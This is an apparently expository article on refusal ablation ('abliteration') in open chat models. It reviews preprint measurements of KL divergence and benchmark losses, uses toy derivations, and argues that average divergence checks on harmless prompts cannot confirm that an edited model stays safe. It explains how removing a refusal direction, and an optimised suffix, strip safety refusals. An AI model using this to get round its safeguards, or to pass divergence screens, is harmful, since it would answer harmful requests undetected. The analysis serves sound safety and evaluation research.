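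The average drop is less than one point on every benchmark in the table, although scores on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, fell for all 13 models. Most changes lie within the 99% confidence interval around the original score. The exceptions are significant drops for Qwen 7B on MMLU and GSM8K, and for Yi 34B on MMLU and WinoGrande. Qwen 7B's GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, meaning it solved about one-eighth fewer problems than before.

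A change inside the 99% interval can still be real. The standard error of a GSM8K score is about 1.3 points, so the interval extends more than three points either side, and a real loss of two points in a single model would usually go undetected. Of the 52 changes in the table, 36 are drops, 15 are gains and one is zero, whereas noise alone would produce drops and gains about equally often. This isn't a formal test, because the scores of one model are not independent of each other, but a small real loss of around half a point seems more likely than none.

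A gain on a single benchmark can also be misleading. The researchers ran a 400-question subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Score changes ranged from −2.5 to +3.2 points and averaged zero. Qwen 7B gained the most, although it had lost the most on mathematics. The standard error at that sample size is about two points, so the gain may be due to chance.

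Arditi and colleagues ran the benchmarks without the chat template, following the practice of a public leaderboard. That is reasonable for comparing two versions of one model, but the scores measure the models outside the conversational format people normally use.

Within this group of edits, first-token KL does not predict how much ability a model lost. Llama-2 13B has the highest KL but lost almost nothing, and Gemma 7B, with a KL of 0.091, lost even less. Qwen 7B lost by far the most with a KL of 0.069, while Yi 34B has the same KL and much smaller losses. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between KL and the average change on the four benchmarks is about −0.03, where −1 would mean that a higher KL always went with a larger drop in scores. The change in loss on the models' own replies has a somewhat stronger correlation, about −0.3, and the two models with significant drops are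 among the three whose loss rose most. With only 13 models, even the stronger correlation could be due to chance. The selection step had also removed every direction with a large divergence, and the narrow range of KL values that remains makes any relationship hard to detect.

### Edits with larger effects

Edits selected for low divergence barely change a model's outputs on harmless text, but not every edit called abliteration has so little effect.

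Young's 2025 preprint compares four open-source implementations on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Much of the comparison is about whether the software runs on each model. The KL figures cover eight models and one implementation, which automatically searches for an edit that keeps both KL and refusals low. The search trades one off against the other and sets no hard limit on KL.

The results fall into three groups. DeepSeek 7B (0.043 nats), Llama-3.1 8B (0.056) and Zephyr 7B (0.076) are in the same range as the 2024 edits. Qwen3 8B (0.210), Yi-1.5 9B (0.248) and Mistral 7B (0.317) are at two to three times the 0.1 limit. StableLM-2 12B (1.605) and Qwen2.5 7B (1.646) are far higher. In the invented two-token case, the likelier token's probability would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.07 to produce a divergence of about 1.6 nats. Users would probably notice that such a model's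 replies opened differently.

Models with higher KL on harmless text also tended to refuse more often after the edit, with a correlation of 0.87 between KL and remaining refusals. That correlation depends heavily on StableLM-2 and Qwen2.5, and drops to about 0.3 across the other six models. The safer reading is that the search found no good edit on some models, so it changed their harmless outputs a lot and still left much of the refusal in place.

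Young ran benchmarks before and after editing on three models, this time with three of the implementations. Two of them are single-pass methods, which remove a direction without a search. GSM8K varied most:

| Model | First-token KL, search-based edit | GSM8K before editing | Change, search-based edit | Change, first single-pass method | Change, second single-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
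| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.248 | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Mean | | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Yi-1.5 9B had the largest drop. Its arithmetic score fell from 70.89% to 52.08%, far more than sampling error could explain. The same edit lowered its MMLU and HellaSwag scores by only about 1.6 and 1.5 points, so checking only general knowledge and common sense would have missed most of the damage. Young points out that multi-step arithmetic is fragile because one intermediate error makes the final answer wrong.

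Young also suggests that refusal may share internal machinery with mathematical reasoning. But both single-pass methods left Yi-1.5's mathematics score about where it was, which makes this less plausible as a general explanation. It seems more likely that one particular edit caused the damage than that removing refusal did. However, Young reports KL alongside refusal rates only for the search-based edits. An edit that did almost nothing would also preserve the benchmark scores, so without knowing how much refusal the other edits removed, we can't conclude from the small changes in the last two columns that removing refusal does little damage to benchmark performance. All the figures come from single runs, and the benchmark runs used models compressed to eight bits per weight.

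Here too, a higher KL did not mean more damage. Mistral has the highest KL of the three models, but its scores barely dropped, while DeepSeek has the lowest, well under 0.1, and lost 4.5 points on GSM8K. That loss is a little over twice the standard error of a difference between two independent scores, so it is probably real but not certain. A KL limit of 0.1 would have rejected the Mistral edit and passed the DeepSeek one.

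Some of the variation comes from what the direction contains. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares standard ablation with a modified version on five models from the Qwen3-VL and Ministral families. The modified version first removes the difference-in-means vector's overlap with a set of directions for abilities and styles, such as logic, coding and the grammar of negative commands. Cristofano measured divergence and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

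| Model | First-token KL, standard | First-token KL, modified | Perplexity before | Change, standard | Change, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.622 | 0.018 | 7.27 | +1.57 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 2.088 | 0.044 | 6.41 | +0.43 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.337 | 0.016 | 5.67 | +0.66 | 0.00 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.097 | 0.018 | 20.73 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.723 | 0.026 | 14.18 | +1.00 | +0.04 |

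The standard edits raised the loss by 0.002 to 0.195 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.027 on The Pile in the 2024 measurements. The texts differ, but four of the five increases are more than twice that maximum. Cristofano's standard edits apparently did not go through a selection step like the one Arditi and colleagues used, which would help explain the larger increases. The preprint also introduces the modified method, so Cristofano had less reason to optimize the standard one.

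The KL figures need more caution than the perplexities. Cristofano measured KL at the end of WikiText passages instead of chat prompts, and put the edited model's distribution first in the formula, so the figures are not directly comparable with Arditi's or Young's. They also fit poorly with the perplexities. On text that a model predicts well, the rise in loss per token should be roughly the size of the average KL divergence. For Qwen3-VL 4B, the loss rose by 0.065 nats while the KL was 2.088, about 32 times as large. Reversing the formula could explain part of this, but a mismatch this large suggests that the single position Cristofano measured is not typical of running text.

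Cristofano reports perplexity on mathematics and code only for the modified edits, so the preprint doesn't establish that standard ablation damages these abilities. With the modified edits, perplexity rose by at most 0.04 on GSM8K and fell in all five models on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The preprint doesn't report benchmark accuracy, where Young's results suggest serious damage would appear.

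### Measurements on more recent models

The models that Arditi and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for newer ones. One useful check is to compare the effect of removing the refusal direction with that of removing a random one. If removing any direction shifts a score by half a point, a half-point shift after abliteration can't be attributed to refusal specifically. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), a preprint mainly about whether models notice that someone else wrote the start of their reply, includes this comparison for six models on 1,000 MMLU questions.

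| Model | MMLU before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

In five of the six models, removing the refusal direction changed the MMLU score by less than a point, and four of those five scores rose. Removing the random direction had effects of a similar size. Qwen3 32B dropped 2.1 points, but the standard error with 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so this could be noise. MMLU is also less sensitive to damage because the model only has to name the right letter. The preprint has no equivalent comparison for multi-step mathematics, where Young's 2025 data show the largest losses.

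Young's 2026 preprint covers the newest models with published results. Its selection rule accepted only edits with a first-token KL of 0.1 or less, but across the 42 edited models, the average score on five benchmarks still changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points.

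## Why harmless outputs barely change when the direction is removed

Directional ablation moves an activation by exactly the size of its component along $\hat r$. If ordinary requests produce activations with small components along $\hat r$, the edit barely moves them, and the model's scores for the next token barely change. For small changes in these scores, KL divergence scales with the square of the change, so it shrinks even faster. This explanation fits most of the 2024 measurements, but it assumes that harmless activations lie close to zero along the direction, which is not true in some models.

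### How far the edit moves an activation

The cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction is the activation's component along that direction divided by the activation's length. Ablation removes this component, so it moves the activation by a fraction of its length equal to the absolute value of the cosine. At a cosine of 0.1, the activation moves by a tenth of its length and ends up 99.5% as long. At 0.5, it moves by half its length and ends up 87% as long. The fraction matters more than the absolute distance because transformers normally rescale an activation to a standard size before passing it to a module.

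Arditi and colleagues measured this cosine in Qwen 1.8B at the last token of the prompt, using 128 harmful instructions that the model refused and 128 harmless ones that it did not. It was very high for the harmful instructions and much lower for the harmless ones. They then added to each harmful instruction a seemingly nonsensical string that they had optimised to stop the model refusing. The cosine dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. So in this model, a low component goes with answering even when the request is harmful. That result comes from a single string, but the gap between harmful and harmless instructions also appeared in four chat models and their base models, so the direction already separated the two kinds of request before safety training.

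The preprint *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traced the gap between harmful and harmless activations to particular modules in four more recent models. Attention modules made the largest individual contributions. On harmless prompts, their outputs tended to be at right angles to the refusal direction or to point against it. Ablation doesn't change outputs at right angles to the direction, but when outputs point against it, ablation removes their negative component just as it would a positive one.

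Subtracting the whole difference-in-means vector raised the loss on the models' own replies about 13 times as much as ablation did. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the position of harmless activations also explains this difference. Subtraction moves every activation by the same distance, the gap between the two means. This brings harmful activations close to where harmless ones lie, but it pushes harmless activations well outside their usual range, as Arditi and colleagues show in a plot for Gemma 7B. Ablation also moves harmful activations a long way, but it moves harmless ones much less.

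### Why a small shift produces an even smaller divergence

The derivation below is an illustration of the general principle and does not describe any particular model. Suppose that the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and that the edit changes the token's score before the softmax, its logit, by $\delta_i$. The edited model's probability is then

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\delta_i}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\delta}]},$$

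where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over tokens weighted by the original probabilities. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\delta}] - \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

The equality is exact. The approximation comes from expanding the first term for small $\delta$. The expansion begins with $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$, which the second term cancels, and the next part is half the variance. Raising every logit by the same amount produces no divergence, since only differences between the shifts matter. A token the original model almost never chooses has little weight in the variance, so its logit can move a fair distance without adding much divergence.

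Now suppose that each logit responds in proportion to the activation's component $s$ along $\hat r$. Removing the component changes the logit of token $i$ by $-s\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the token's sensitivity to the direction, so that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(g).$$

Halving the component cuts the divergence to a quarter. The divergence also depends on the prompt, because $\mathrm{Var}_p(g)$ gives most weight to the tokens that are likely after that prompt. If a direction mainly affects the choice between refusing and complying, removing it changes the output little on prompts where refusal was already unlikely.

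The approximation can also be used to estimate logit shifts from published KL values. The 2024 edits had a mean first-token KL of 0.058 nats, which corresponds to logit shifts with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2 \times 0.058} \approx 0.34$. When one token's logit rises by 0.34 relative to another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 1.4. KL values from 0.014 to 0.092 nats correspond to standard deviations from 0.17 to 0.43.

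### A toy model with two tokens

The same edit can affect two prompts very differently, as in an invented model with only two possible first tokens, "refuse" and "comply". Let the log-odds of refusing be $2s - 6$, where $s$ is the activation's component along the refusal direction. Ablation sets $s$ to zero, so for every prompt the log-odds become $-6$ and the probability of refusal becomes 0.25%.

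| Prompt | Component $s$ | Refusal before | Refusal after | KL divergence (nats) | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| Harmful | 6 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 5.97 | 0.18 |

The harmful prompt's component along the direction is 12 times as large as the harmless prompt's, but its divergence is about 2,400 times as large. If divergence grew with the square of the component, it would be only 144 times as large. The rest of the difference arises because the edit reverses the outcome on the harmful prompt but only makes an unlikely refusal less likely on the harmless one.

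The last column shows that the approximation is about a third too high for the harmless prompt and more than thirty times too low for the harmful one. The second error is so large because the approximation uses only the original probabilities. The original model nearly always refuses the harmful prompt, so the formula treats the large shift in the "refuse" logit almost as if it applied equally to every logit, which would leave the output unchanged. The variance formula is therefore useful for estimating small changes on harmless prompts, but not for prompts on which refusal disappears.

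The toy model also shows that KL can stay low even when the activation moves a long way. Suppose we subtract 5.5, the gap between the two prompts, instead of ablating. The harmless prompt's component falls from 0.5 to −5, and its refusal probability falls from 0.67% to about one in nine million. The activation moves 11 times as far as it did under ablation, and the divergence is 27 times as large, but at 0.067 nats it is still below the usual limit of 0.1. In a real network, a displacement that large would probably also affect other tokens, which the two-token model can't represent.

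### What the measurements support

The toy model's log-odds of −6 is realistic. In the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied, the average refusal score on harmful validation prompts, also a log-odds, was between −14.4 and −4.25 after ablation, with a median of about −5.4. Before ablation, every one of those prompts scored above zero.

The components of 0.5 and 6 and the slope of 2 are invented. The measured cosines show that harmful prompts produce larger components than harmless ones, but not how a component's size affects the probability of refusal or whether that relationship is linear. The toy model also applies the edit only once, just before the output. Real ablation applies it after every module and at every token, so later layers receive changed inputs and may respond in ways that no single component describes.

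The toy model also gives too low a divergence for harmless prompts, at 0.0025 nats, less than a twentieth of the measured mean. Either ablation also changes the relative probabilities of ordinary opening words, or a few of the validation prompts were borderline and the original model had a fair chance of refusing them. We can't tell which from the published averages.

Finally, ablation in the toy model acts directly on the "refuse" token, but real ablation doesn't make the words of a refusal unavailable. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, it did so word for word. The edit had removed the link between a harmful request and a refusal, but the model could still write the same words for another reason. This helps explain why the edit need not degrade ordinary text that contains such phrases.

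### When zero is the wrong place to stop

Marshall and colleagues, who doubt that a component of zero means "no refusal", describe refusal as an affine function of the activation, which means a linear function plus a constant. Its strength depends on the distance from some reference point $x_0$:

$$\text{strength of refusal} \;\propto\; \hat r^\top (x - x_0).$$

Plain ablation treats the origin as the reference point. The affine version uses the mean harmless activation $\nu$:

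$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top (x - \nu).$$

If the edit instead sets the component to its harmless average, a typical harmless activation hardly moves, even if its component is large. When that average is zero, this edit is identical to plain ablation. Marshall and colleagues accept that plain ablation removes all the information a linear readout could extract about the concept, but they object that the resulting activation may be meaningless to the rest of the network.

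Moving the toy model's origin can make plain ablation change a harmless output greatly. If we lower every component by 6 and change the log-odds of refusing to $2s + 6$, the harmless prompt has a component of −5.5 and the harmful one a component of 0, but their refusal probabilities are still 0.67% and 99.75%. Plain ablation leaves the harmful activation where it is, so the model still refuses that prompt. It moves the harmless activation from −5.5 to 0, which raises that prompt's refusal probability to 99.75%, with a KL divergence of 5.92 nats. The affine edit instead sets both components to −5.5, so the harmless prompt has a divergence of zero and the harmful prompt's refusal probability falls to 0.67%.

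The difference-in-means vector is the same in both versions of the toy model, because the offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. You therefore can't tell from that vector alone whether plain ablation will change the outputs on harmless prompts, and would have to look at the harmless mean or test the edited model. Young likewise lists the direction's overlap with the harmless mean as a known weakness of the standard edit.

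The clearest practical example is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the recurrent network whose output became nonsense after plain ablation. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and found that plain ablation was too strong an intervention, unlike in Llama 2. The offset probably mattered, since adding it back restored readable text. But they illustrate the failure with one prompt and give no failure rate. They also edited a single layer, which they chose by inspecting the results, and they warn that a poor choice of layer can produce nonsense too.

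### Harmless activations at the last layer

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, a preprint, studied the same problem at the one place where they could calculate the edit's effect exactly. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain before the softmax. An edit made there changes the vector of logits $z$ in a simple way. Apart from a positive scale factor, which never changes the ranking of tokens, the new logits are

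$$z - \sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta\; f,$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine between the activation and the direction, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $f$ is a fixed list of numbers that gives the direction's effect on each token. For small cosines, combining this with the variance approximation gives a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,d\cos^2\theta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(f)$. At this layer, the quadratic rule follows from the structure of the model and doesn't need the toy model's assumptions. The logit formula also held up in practice: across eight models and three ways of removing refusal, it predicted the edited model's first token on 96.1% of prompts. It doesn't apply to edits at earlier layers, whose effects pass through further attention modules.

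Whether the edit affects harmless text therefore depends on the cosine between the text's activations and the refusal direction, and Dang and Ngo found that this cosine can be large. Last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin. In the three models where they checked, the mean harmless activation and the mean of all activations had cosines of 0.83 to 0.99 in absolute value. If the refusal direction overlaps with this shared direction, every ordinary prompt has a sizeable component along the refusal direction.

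In Llama-3.2 3B, for example, the average cosine between the activations and the direction was 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. The direction separated the two groups well, but ablating it moved the activations in both by about 30% of their length, in opposite directions. Ablation substantially changed the wording of 44% of replies to harmless requests, while 86% of replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. Good separation between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not enough to keep harmless outputs stable, because the harmless prompts must also have a cosine near zero.

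The results of correcting for the overlap support this explanation. In the four models with the most overlap, the correction raised the share of harmless replies that stayed close to the original by 12 to 40 percentage points. In the four with the least overlap, it changed that share by at most 5 points.

Correcting the average is not always enough, because harmless activations also differ from each other. If $s$ is the component on a random harmless prompt, then

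$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = (\mathbb{E}[s])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Under the quadratic approximation, the average divergence grows with the left-hand side. Adding an offset, as Marshall and colleagues do, removes the first term on the right but not the second. Dang and Ngo compared an offset with their own correction. In the four models with the most overlap, harmless prompts were more spread out along the direction under the offset. In the three with the most overlap, the offset also changed more of the harmless replies, by 39 to 46 percentage points. Dang and Ngo applied the offset at the last layer, whereas Marshall and colleagues edit near the middle of the network, so the result doesn't show how well the original method performs.

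A reply's wording can change a lot without its quality dropping. The researchers counted a reply as rewritten if it was less than 50% similar to the original, so even a competent paraphrase can count as rewritten. Plain ablation rewrote up to 88% of harmless replies in one model, yet no edit moved scores by more than 0.7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that scores only the chosen letter. When another model compared replies from the edited and original models, neither version led by more than 10 points in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and edit.

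In other cases the edit does damage ability. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the output of every module up to a chosen layer and measured the effect on four models. In Gemma-2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral Small 3.2, neither MMLU nor GSM8K fell by more than 1.6 points. Phi-4 Mini lost 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. Its perplexity on The Pile rose from 9.64 to 12.23, an increase in loss of about 0.24 nats, roughly nine times the largest rise in the 2024 measurements. The researchers attribute this to the direction being entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, harmless texts differ along the direction in ways that matter to the task, and a correction to the average would not preserve those differences. The benchmark scores alone can't confirm this, since a large offset could also do damage. The loss is avoidable, though, because a more limited edit kept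 most of the effect on refusal and lowered Phi-4 Mini's score by at most 2 points on either benchmark.

### Why some models collapse

The approximation assumes small shifts, and collapse happens when the shifts are as large as the differences between the logits. At the last layer, the edit adds the same pattern $f$ at every step, scaled by the cosine. If this pattern is weak compared with the normal spread of the logits, the next token still depends on the text so far. If it is stronger, the model picks the tokens the pattern boosts at nearly every step, regardless of the text, and the reply becomes repetitive.

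Dang and Ngo divided the standard deviation of the added pattern across the vocabulary by that of the model's own logits. They calculated this ratio on harmful prompts for 144 combinations of model, edit and calibration sample. It exceeded 1 in only six, all plain ablation of Gemma-2 9B, where it averaged 1.03 and about half of the replies degenerated into repetition. In the other 138, the ratio was at most 0.90 and an average of 0.6% of replies degenerated. Correcting for the overlap reduced the rate of degenerate replies in Gemma-2 9B from 50% to 1%, which suggests that the shared direction was the cause. The evidence for a threshold near 1 is much weaker, because the ratio exceeded 1 in only one model.

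The same mechanism may explain the failure of Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, where plain ablation was also too strong an intervention. But Gemma-2 9B repeated the same word, whereas the RWKV model produced a jumble of digits, punctuation and fragments of words. Marshall and colleagues edited an earlier layer, so the damage passed through later layers before reaching the output, and the last-layer calculation can't show what happened in them.

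## What a small average divergence does and does not establish

Suppose that someone who hosts an edited chat model runs it and the original on 100 everyday requests and finds an average first-token KL of 0.05 nats. To conclude that the edited model is as safe as the original, the host has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The two models' outputs are close on a prompt set B.
2. B represents the requests that the model will receive in use.
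3. Therefore, the model's safety-relevant behaviour has not changed.

The second premise fails for refusal ablation. B contains requests that the original model answers without refusing, so it leaves out the requests on which refusal matters, where the edit has its largest effect. B may still be a fair sample of everyday traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100 harmless prompts are a good guide to what a typical user will see. But safety depends on how the model handles the one harmful request, which those prompts don't include.

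The first premise is also weaker than it sounds, because outputs can be close on average, or at the first token, and still differ on some prompts or later in a reply.

### Where people use divergence checks

Divergence checks are common in work on quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Developers usually validate a quantised model by comparing its benchmark scores with the original's, but this can miss many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. About as many answers improved as got worse, so the changes cancelled out in the score.

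They therefore recommend reporting two measures of distance from the original: the share of these switches, which they call flips, and a KL divergence averaged over every token of every answer option and every question. On MMLU the two had a rank correlation of 0.981. They want a quantised model to be a drop-in replacement for the original, with little effect on users, but they don't claim that a small distance guarantees this. They describe flips as only a warning and accept that any metric calculated on standard benchmarks may not be enough to predict how a model performs in real use.

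Later work has the same purpose. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports two other distances alongside accuracy for five models at successive levels of quantisation. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examines whether such measures can predict which quantised model will do better on a task. It separates flips into "leapfrogs", where only the quantised model is right, and "drops", where only the original is. The change in score is the number of leapfrogs minus drops, divided by the number of questions, so the total number of flips doesn't determine whether a model got better or worse. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that studies in this area average divergence over a benchmark and use the average to judge the quantisation method.

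Another use is to check which model a company is running. API customers can't inspect a model's weights, and the provider may have quantised or fine-tuned it without telling them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They count how often two replies have the same character at the same position, and test whether replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources. If they do, the API is probably serving something other than the trusted copy. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

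This test checks whether two models' output distributions are identical on a chosen set of prompts, not whether the models are close, and the result can depend on the prompts. One provider's Llama-3.1 8B passed on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on coding problems and on general instructions. The replies to those two sets were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, using science and mathematics questions and two sets of harmful requests. It warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful serving, because the test covers only the evaluated samples.

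In abliteration studies, KL on harmless prompts measures side effects. Young's 2025 preprint describes values below 0.1 as excellent preservation, meaning that the edit removed refusal while barely disturbing anything else. Three of its eight edited models were below that value: Zephyr 7B, which still refused 2 of 100 harmful prompts, DeepSeek 7B, which refused 16, and Llama-3.1 8B, which refused 24. Zephyr's low count is weak evidence about the edit, because its developers trained it without explicit attention to safety. But the other two had ordinary safety training, and they also had a KL well below 0.1 and answered most harmful prompts, which an edit's maker would count as a success.

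There is little evidence for 0.1 as a general threshold, and the same value can mean quite different things on different text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and counted how often the most probable next token changed. For a given KL, it changed about twice as often on Wikipedia text as on mathematics problems. The paper's median ratios imply that 0.1 nats corresponds to changes at about 15% of positions on the Wikipedia text and 7% on the mathematics. On the mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. These figures are averages over whole texts, so the percentages don't apply directly to first-token KL.

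Young's 2026 preprint repeats its selection of edits at limits of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Some of its conclusions about which kind of edit loses more effectiveness on newer models depend on the limit.

### Prompts outside the test set

An average over B gives no weight to prompts outside B. In the toy model with two possible first tokens, ablation produced a divergence of 0.0025 nats on a harmless prompt and 5.97 nats on a harmful one that the original model refused 99.75% of the time. Three different edits could have this same effect on the harmless prompt but result in refusal rates of 99.75%, 50% and 0.25% on the harmful one. Their divergences on the harmful prompt would be 0, 0.68 and 5.97 nats, but a screen that uses only the harmless prompt would give all three a score of 0.0025 nats.

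Even zero divergence on harmless prompts would not show that an edit preserves the model's behavior on harmful ones. The harmless prompt's component along the refusal direction was 0.5, and the harmful prompt's was 6. An edit that removed only components larger than 1 would produce zero divergence on the harmless prompt but would still stop the model from refusing the harmful one.

Extrapolating from B requires a reason to think that the edit affects other prompts in much the same way. There is some reason to think this of quantisation, because its rounding errors are spread across the network, and Felicio found that compression methods move the gap between the two most probable tokens much as random noise would. Such noise isn't aimed at refusal, so its effect on ordinary requests is at least a rough guide to its effect on harmful ones. Felicio doesn't extend the result to fine-tuning, which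 "must be checked, not assumed".

Fine-tuning can also change a model's outputs on unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a set of programming examples and tested it on Wikipedia paragraphs. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. They conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of prompt. The effects of refusal ablation are much more confined, at least in models where harmless activations have small components along the ablated direction. A divergence check that works well for quantisation or fine-tuning may therefore be poor at detecting refusal ablation.

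### Rare prompts in a mixed pool

Adding harmful requests to the test set fixes the omission, but averaging can still hide them. If a share $w$ of the prompts are ones that the original refuses, the screen's average is

$$\bar D = (1-w)\,D_{\text{harmless}} + w\,D_{\text{refused}}.$$

The table uses the toy model's values. The middle column is for an edit that lowers refusal on harmful prompts from 99.75% to 0.25%, and the last column is for one that lowers it to 50%.

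| Share of refused prompts | Average KL, refusal falls to 0.25% | Average KL, refusal falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% | 0.0085 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 0.062 | 0.0092 |
| 2% | 0.122 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.599 | 0.070 |

If refused prompts make up 1% of the pool, an edit that almost eliminates refusal has an average divergence of 0.062 nats and passes. It exceeds the 0.1 limit only when their share is above about 1.6%, so in a set of 100 prompts it passes with one refused prompt and fails with two. The edit that halves refusal would pass until the share reached about 14%, although a model that complies with half of harmful requests is hardly safe.

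These figures depend on the toy model's very low divergence on harmless prompts. With the 2024 edits' mean of 0.058 nats instead, fully removing refusal crosses the limit when refused prompts make up about 0.7% of the set, and a single refused prompt in 100 raises the average to 0.117. The model then fails the check, but the average doesn't identify the cause, because an edit that changed every harmless reply slightly more could have the same average and leave refusal intact.

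A random sample of real traffic may also contain no harmful prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Limiting the divergence on each prompt separately would prevent a large change on a few prompts from being averaged away, but it can't detect a change on a kind of prompt that the sample lacks.

### How far a probability can move at 0.1 nats

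A KL divergence also limits how much any single probability can change. By Pinsker's inequality, for any event $A$,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

An event here is any set of possible first tokens, such as all the tokens that could begin a refusal. The largest difference in probability over all events is the total variation distance, one of the measures in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. At 0.1 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$, so a model can stay within the limit on a prompt while the probability of some event changes by up to 22 percentage points.

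Changes of nearly that size are possible. If the probability of an event falls from 61.1% to 38.9% and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.100 nats. If the event is that the reply opens with a warning, the model goes from usually giving one to usually omitting it.

The actual limit depends on the starting probability. If the original model refuses a prompt 99.75% of the time and the divergence on that prompt is 0.1 nats, the edited model must still refuse at least about 89% of the time. But KL can also stay small when the edited model starts doing something the original almost never did. If the edit raises an event's probability from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the divergence is only 0.0997 nats, even though the event is now 100 times as likely.

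The output distributions of compressed models typically shift less than Pinsker's inequality allows. Felicio found that their total variation was between 0.44 and 0.51 times the square root of KL, while the inequality allows about 0.71. At a position with a KL of 0.1, that is a shift of roughly 14 to 16 percentage points. The same ratio may not hold for an edit aimed at one behaviour.

Felicio also proves that the most probable token can change only if the total variation is at least half of that token's lead over the runner-up. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.1 on a prompt therefore rules out a change in the first token under greedy decoding if that token led by more than about 45 percentage points in the original model.

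These limits apply to individual prompts, but screens normally use an average. An average of 0.1 nats over 100 prompts is a total of 10 nats, which could in principle all come from one prompt. Reversing the outcome on the toy model's harmful prompt took 5.97 nats.

Pinsker's inequality is more useful when the divergence is measured on prompts where safety is at stake. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that teaches a model to keep refusing when someone disables the neurons most involved in refusal. The proof that this method lowers an upper bound on successful attacks assumes a limit on the KL divergence between the model with and without those neurons, averaged over unsafe requests. If the defence lowers the probability that an attacker can exploit the neurons by 30 percentage points, the divergence can be at most $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$ nats. The guarantee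 also needs several other assumptions, including that attackers can exploit each neuron independently.

### The rest of the reply

First-token KL can miss a change in behaviour. Suppose both models always begin their reply to some request with "I", but the original goes on to say that it can't help and the edited model goes on to say that it can. The first-token KL is zero. If their distributions at a later token differ as they did on the toy model's harmful prompt, the KL at that token is 5.97 nats.

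Small differences can also accumulate. By the chain rule, the divergence over a full reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each position. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a total divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out any change in what the whole reply says once the total reaches 2 nats, where its limit is 100 percentage points. At this rate, that happens after 40 tokens.

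Even a total that large may reflect only different wording, since two models can give the same advice in different sentences. The total is no better than the first term at distinguishing a paraphrase from a change in substance.

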